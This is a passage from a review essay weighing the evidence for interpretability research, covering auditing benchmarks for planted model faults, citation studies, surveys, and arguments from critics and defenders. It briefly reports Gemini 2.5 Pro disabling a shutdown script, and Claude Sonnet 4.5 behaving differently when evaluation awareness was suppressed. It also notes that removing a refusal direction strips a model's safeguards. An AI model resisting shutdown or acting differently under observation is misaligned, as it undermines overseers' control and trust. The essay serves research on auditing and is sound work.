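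The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could converse with each target model and use one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The best tools elicited text from the target rather than reading its activations. One has the target continue plain text outside the chat format (text completion), another has it write the user's next message, and a third lets the auditor supply the first words of the target's answer (prefilling). Each worked well only when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for it.

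| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a second model writing prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Internal tools raised the auditor's average success rate only for the easiest targets, from 40.2% to 46.9%. These targets had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For targets with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens brought little benefit for any type of target. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activation directly into predictions of the next token.

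SAEs did help in individual cases. One model opposed AI regulation, and the auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 runs through conversation alone. With an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance, the auditor found it in eight runs. But prefilling with a second model succeeded in 15 runs.

The auditing agent was part of the problem. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce the right evidence without leading the agent to the right conclusion. A more capable agent might narrow this gap.

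Plain questioning should work less well on a model that gives false reasons for its decisions. Pando, the benchmark built to control for what questioning alone can reveal, tests this. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on up to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

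When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools, which measure how strongly each fact affects the answer, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these three methods mostly show which facts are in the input, whereas gradients show which ones matter for the decision.

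### The Model Organism Lottery

All these results depend on the planted faults being about as easy to find as natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

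They then tried to detect the quirks with four tools that examine a model's internals, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Success varied widely with the training method, even though the models behaved alike. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, tool and base model. For the one quirk the researchers checked, reshuffling the training data made little difference, so the variation was not just random noise.

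The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the data for a normal stage of post-training, instead of adding a separate round at the end. It usually produced one of the models whose quirks were hardest to detect. Quirks were also harder to detect in models that learned them by imitating another altered model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained ones. Mixing in unrelated data, a common remedy for unrealistically easy targets, was unreliable. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder for the oracles to detect in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

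The tools generally worked best when they could compare the altered model with the original, as the two perfect entries in the backdoor competition did. Developers of a new model often have no clean version to compare it with.

These models had about a billion weights and trivial quirks, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large models. But the study makes it hard to generalise from a success rate on a single target. The 12–15% success rate for natural language autoencoders comes from one model that learned about its fault from invented documents. AuditBench varied the training method, and success varied with it, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest type of target and 22.2% for the hardest. But AuditBench did not match how strongly its models showed each behaviour, so part of the gap may reflect how obvious the behaviour was.

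Planting a fault can also make a model unrealistically *hard* to read. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models and found that training had damaged their general abilities. Their score on a conversation test was 85.7% of the original model's. When the researchers planted the same rules by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most ability. In 19 models from the Lottery study, it also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

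Pando's poor result for the logit lens may therefore partly reflect damaged models. The same damage can also make plain questioning less effective, because a model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" may be unable to explain itself. That would make the internal tools look better than they are.

Findings that recur across different targets are least affected by this criticism. The most consistent is that SAEs gave no reliable overall benefit in the rerun, AuditBench or Pando. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but left them out of their main results because they found little valid signal. The advantage of plain questioning is less certain, since it was small or absent on AuditBench's hardest targets, where no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 points.

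### From finding a fault to repairing it

An auditor wins these games by naming the fault, which Orgad and colleagues would count as an insight but not yet an action. None of the games tested a repair. Casper and colleagues listed removing backdoors as future work. Goodfire's goblin experiment did test repairs, but its researchers already knew what the fault was.

The success rates understate the gap because an AuditBench auditor succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right. A developer who acted on all ten could spend most of the effort on faults that do not exist, and might damage the model. The developer would first have to find out which guess is right, for example by writing a behavioural test for each one.

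How an auditor finds a fault also affects what a developer can do next. If the auditor finds the invented Oxford documents, the developer can delete them and retrain the model. If the auditor reads the motive from activations, the developer learns what is wrong but not which data caused it, and may have to use a more general remedy, such as fine-tuning on good examples. A fuller test would give the auditors' reports to a second team to repair the model, then compare the result with that of a team that used ordinary safety training and had seen no report.

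## Surveys, citation studies and the general case for and against

Experiments and audits test one method at a time, but a claim about the whole field, such as the claim that interpretability has barely influenced how people build models, needs evidence about what other researchers read, cite and use. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) provides the most evidence of this kind, from a citation study and a survey.

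### Who cites interpretability papers

They began with 9,248 papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on language processing. They then added the papers that these cite or are cited by, which gave a network of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. They classed 477 of the conference papers as interpretability and analysis. That category includes any work meant to deepen understanding of a model's behaviour or inner workings, so some of these papers involve no study of the inner workings.

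A few famous papers can dominate a field's citation total, so Mosbach and colleagues calculated how often a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper on another subject from the same year. Among papers from 2023, the interpretability paper had more citations than the machine translation paper 57.1% of the time. Only ethics and large language models did better than interpretability that year. Where conference records show the subjects of both the citing and cited papers, 1,437 of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers (63%) came from papers on other subjects. Interpretability papers made up 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models and 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

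Other researchers evidently read this work. To see how they use it, Mosbach and colleagues took labels from Semantic Scholar, a search engine that automatically classifies citations as background, use of a method or comparison of results. Other papers cite the best-known interpretability papers mostly as background, but cite the best-known papers from other subjects mostly for their methods.

Semantic Scholar also marks some citations as highly influential. Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from other subjects with a highly influential citation to one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Just over a third proposed new methods, and the researchers present these as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability research does not improve models. But some of the methods built on datasets that test models for stereotypes, and such tests require no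 access to a model's internals. The study also lacks a comparison group. A third may be an ordinary rate, since 32% of the 50 most-cited papers from other subjects also proposed new methods.

Of those 50 papers, 22 had a highly influential link to at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work in language processing acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

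Orgad and colleagues say the study shows that the field's impact is "predominantly conceptual", and that most citations do not credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach and Geva co-wrote both papers. The summary is plausible but goes beyond the citation data, because a label such as "background" does not show whether the cited work led researchers to change anything.

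### What researchers say about its influence

The survey supports the conceptual reading more directly. Between March and June 2024, 138 people answered it, and 61% of them did not work on interpretability. The table shows how respondents said the field affects their work.

| Effect on their work | Interpretability researchers | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
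| Changes their picture of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Nine survey respondents said interpretability research had no effect on their work, and 133 considered the field important. Most agreed that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but most did not agree that progress would have been impossible. They rated it most useful for work on bias, where 72% called it very important, and on reasoning, where 63% did. For engineering large language models, 31% called it unimportant.

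People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its contribution to progress lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest this may be because insiders judge the field more accurately, or because outsiders see only its best papers while insiders also read the average ones.

PhD students made up 41% of respondents, and only one respondent was a practitioner outside research, so the survey provides little evidence about use in industry. People who care about interpretability were probably also more likely to answer. One respondent objected that the questions were about whether the field was useful at all, when the harder question is whether it is the best use of limited time and money.

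### What citation counts miss and how success stories are chosen

Citation counts can miss practical influence, because an engineer who reads about attention sinks and changes a line of code doesn't have to cite anyone, and the companies with the leading models publish little about how they build them. The citation study also leaves out much of mechanistic interpretability, which appears at machine-learning conferences, on company blogs and on forums such as LessWrong. It covers papers only up to 2023, before most of the work on sparse autoencoders and before Google and Anthropic reported their current probes.

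Citations can also overstate influence. The AI agent's decision to train only attention layers would add to the citation count of Geva's 2021 paper, although nobody tested whether the decision helped.

Lists of successes have a different problem, because their compilers were looking for them. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are a small fraction of the literature. Papers also tend to describe the attempt that worked. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues mention that the team behind concept ablation fine-tuning tried several unsuccessful methods, and several datasets, before settling on the published version. That is normal in research, but a reader who sees only the final experiment cannot tell how many others failed.

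At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who explicitly criticised them as insufficiently actionable. The other 78% were not necessarily actionable, since their reviewers may not have raised the point. The rate could well be higher elsewhere, because researchers who submit to such a workshop presumably believe that their work has practical uses. On the other hand, the figure may overstate the problem, since one critical reviewer was enough for a paper to count.

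### Hendrycks and Hiscott: a decade of small returns

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field is probably attempting the impossible. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists do not explain behaviour neuron by neuron. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a text that short captured what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same work. Any short explanation must therefore leave things out, and these will tend to include the rare cases in which safety problems often arise.

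Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. Researchers thought they had found what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but a second dataset produced a quite different pattern. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task, but those components explained less when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources.

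The argument from complexity works best against the goal of explaining a model completely. Researchers discovered that a vision transformer was overwriting patches of sky without having to summarise the whole model. But a guarantee of safety has to cover rare cases, and there the argument fits the evidence well. In the tests on artificial activations, most SAE designs recovered the common features and missed the rare ones.

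Hendrycks and Hiscott reject less than their title suggests. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using it look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them, for example to make a model more honest. Potts would count this as interpretability, as would Orgad and colleagues, and steering vectors belong to the same family of methods.

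### Segerie's essay and his second thoughts

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) reviewed the ways interpretability research might reduce risks from AI and found nearly all of them unconvincing. His rule of thumb was that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. About sixteen months later he graded his own claims one by one, which helps show what could change a sceptic's mind.

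He still thought the rule of thumb was basically right, but he was no longer sure it would stay right. He could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. He had previously said that auditing a model for deception by looking inside it was "out of reach". He now considered that a little too strong, and said instead that auditing for deception is currently much simpler *without* interpretability. The later AuditBench comparison supports this view, since the best tools drew out text from the model and did not read its activations.

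Segerie also admitted several mistakes. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, although he still could not see how anyone would use them to show that a model is safe. He had dismissed control through activations as another form of prompting or fine-tuning, but now thought it might offer something new. He also said he had undervalued scientific understanding for its own sake.

He has kept his main objection, which is about priorities. He thinks demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, tests for dangerous abilities and companies' written safety policies have done more for safety than interpretability has. No benchmark result would refute this objection, because a method can beat every rival on its task and still be a poor use of researchers' time.

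Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this is the wrong way to judge new science, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. But Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability.

### Explanations that nobody uses

Other critics want the field to change its methods more than they want it to shrink. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations are often "generated and discarded" without affecting what anyone does. They blame a habit of inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for and how to judge its quality.

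Researchers had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, 11% as formally defining what they were trying to explain, and 11% as testing explanations on people. It classified 76% as demonstrating or discussing a practical use, though discussing a use takes much less work than demonstrating one. These percentages are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks.

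Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods, and the results are more favourable than their thesis. The methods had helped significantly according to 44.1% of respondents, and moderately according to another 32.4%. Yet 44.1% did not know how to check whether an explanation was good, and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and note that earlier research found people enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. In the user studies on spurious cues, people noticed faults in the heatmaps and sometimes recommended the model anyway.

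Neither survey counts how many explanations people discard, so the claim that they "often" do so rests on weaker evidence than the rest. Most respondents had used methods that score the importance of each part of an input, not SAEs or circuits. Moshkovitz and colleagues explicitly exempt research whose main aim is to understand how networks work.

### What the defenders concede

Potts answers the argument from complexity by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. This is a reason to try, but it does not show that the explanations will be short enough to use.

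Potts concedes most of the sceptics' case on safety. The gains so far seem to come mainly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and careful software design. Potts's example is the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o in 2025. As far as the public knows, nobody traced it to a circuit or to particular activations. Potts would have been convinced that interpretability can serve safety if it had played a real part in that case.

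Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, draws the opposite lesson from the same episode. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that behavioural tests had given OpenAI little insight into what it was changing inside the model. Both readings fit the facts. The episode shows a need that interpretability might meet, but not that any existing tool would have met it.

Potts also says that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should, in the near term, rely on large, diverse teams trying to make the model misbehave. Interpretability would be a long-term investment for when such tests begin to fail.

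That time may have come within weeks of the essay. Nanda and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but that subtracting a steering vector for evaluation awareness raised the rate to about 8%. They consider it unlikely, but possible, that the vector itself carried some misaligned concepts. Of the cases that defenders cite, this comes closest to the safety success that Potts found missing, although it improved a test rather than the model.

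### The argument from urgency

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), argues for speeding up interpretability research, which he describes as racing against the growing intelligence of models. He compares questioning a model that might be deceptive to trying to identify terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would find most of a model's faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and expects one within five to ten years. But he thinks AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

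On those dates, the scan would come too late. Amodei replies that partial progress also helps, and proposes ways to gain time, including more research and tighter controls on chip exports to China. He also concedes that a gap remains between theory and practical value. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, and knowing all of them would not be enough to know what to do.

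The urgent need for interpretability makes a working method valuable, but it isn't evidence that researchers will find one. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In the 2026 blind tests, internal tools found planted faults only some of the time, which is far short of that goal.

### Curiosity or problems first

Nanda and colleagues report that they made a mistake in 2024. They spent much of that year making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how much accuracy would make one useful. They learned more once they tried SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, where a plain probe did better.

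They now begin with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, choose a proxy task on current models, and try the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they started by reading its written reasoning, in which the model seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. It always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, so they did not need to examine its activations.

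Bau (2025) replied in *In Defense of Curiosity* with the example of Galileo's telescope. Around 1600, glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for useful spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used such lenses to build a telescope, which impressed the Venetian Senate because it showed distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, with no practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity for discovery because it is the first example of rational thought outside living things that people can take apart.

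Orgad and colleagues cite Bau for the view that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Bau's essay goes further, arguing that researchers should pursue questions such as what thinking is even if the answers have no practical use. Several people in the survey by Mosbach and colleagues took the same view, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Because this view does not depend on practical results, a thin record of improved models does not count against it, and it is not evidence that the research makes AI safer.

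When a reader objected that Galileo was working on the great questions of his time and was not idly curious, Bau agreed and revised the text. This brings the two sides closer, since Nanda and colleagues also support some research driven by curiosity. They suggest limiting free exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that would confirm the result.

### Can metrics crowd out understanding?

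In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh criticizes the compromise of keeping interpretability tools, such as probes and steering vectors, while judging success by a chosen downstream metric, and calls it "quietly broken". Nanda and colleagues also see a danger in this approach, because a lie detector that catches only a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic deception. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives two separate reasons for having tasks. They provide an objective test that guards against false findings, and if the test tracks something that matters, it also guards against findings that are true but useless.

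The work on Sonnet 4.5, Nanda and colleagues' own best example, complicates their advice because it did not start from a metric. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a final result but not for guiding the research. His team spent a month or two on another project, about a model's "assistant" character, before it had a clear goal. Nanda and colleagues accept that this project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with a metric. They attribute the team's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

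One commenter on the post went further, arguing that the most important breakthroughs almost never come with a plan for their use and that Newton or Darwin could not have written one. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Famous discoveries, like lists of successes, are poor evidence here because they leave out the curious researchers who found nothing.

### Does informal analysis count?

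Much of the disagreement turns on what people are willing to call interpretability. The table shows how the record grows as the definition widens.

| Definition | What it adds to the record |
| --- | --- |
| Working out a network's mechanisms | Induction heads as a motive for H3 and Mamba; the memory account behind ROME |
| Any reading or changing of activations | Registers, attention sinks, steering vectors, and the probes in Gemini and Claude |
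| Any analysis that deepens understanding | Influence functions, the sorting of errors that led to Based, tests for stereotypes |

Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize work in the first row, while Potts defends work in all three rows. Nanda and colleagues classify the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as a use of model internals but not as interpretability, because its purpose was control. They add that the label does not matter to them, but it matters to anyone deciding what to fund, because success with simple probes does not justify another large project on circuits. The experiments can show which tools produced the results, although evidence cannot settle how to define interpretability.

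### Which baseline is fair?

The same method can be the baseline in one study and the interpretability result in another. In Google DeepMind's test of SAEs, the linear probe was the simple baseline, and it outperformed them. In the later work on Gemini, probes were the method under test and prompted language models were the baseline. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he was "a big convert to probes", a "really boring" technique that works.

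A fair test for a developer compares an interpretability method with whatever they would otherwise have used, given the same resources. By that standard, AxBench's result in favour of prompting is relevant to ordinary steering, and the small amount of compute that probes need is relevant to monitoring. Discovery is harder to test fairly, because researchers have run the rival probes only after an SAE had shown what to look for.

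Segerie instead compares interpretability research with what the same people could have achieved in another area of AI safety. None of the experiments, surveys or citation counts measures that.

### How long should the field have?

Hendrycks and Hiscott count more than a decade of effort on interpretability, but Orgad and colleagues call the field young because the models it studies took their present form only in the past five years. Potts notes that neural networks were once mocked as a dead end. That example shows that a dismissed field can recover, but not how often this happens.

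The documented successes offer some evidence that useful findings tended to prove useful quickly, which favours the short horizons of Nanda and colleagues. Researchers described register tokens and attention sinks in 2023, and by 2025 Meta and OpenAI had released models with design changes that reflected these findings. Induction heads helped to motivate a new architecture within about a year. Probes are the exception, since researchers were using them to catalogue what language models represent by 2019 at the latest, and Google and Anthropic reported their current systems in 2026. The list also cannot yet include any finding that needs 15 years to prove useful.

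### Are gains in capability good for safety?

The successes that Potts lists made models faster, cheaper or more accurate. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly may consider them harmful. Because of this worry, Segerie's original essay questioned whether researchers should publish their findings at all. He withdrew that part in his self-review because he judged that interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities and seemed better at removing abilities than adding them. But he did not rule out that it could one day lead to a much more efficient way of training models.

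There is little evidence of how large the effect is. Several openly released models use designs related to this research, but nobody has measured how much slower progress would have been without it.

The same finding can also be used to make models safer or less safe. Researchers discovered that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Goodfire used such a direction to find the preference pairs that were making models less safe. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove the direction so that the model stops refusing.
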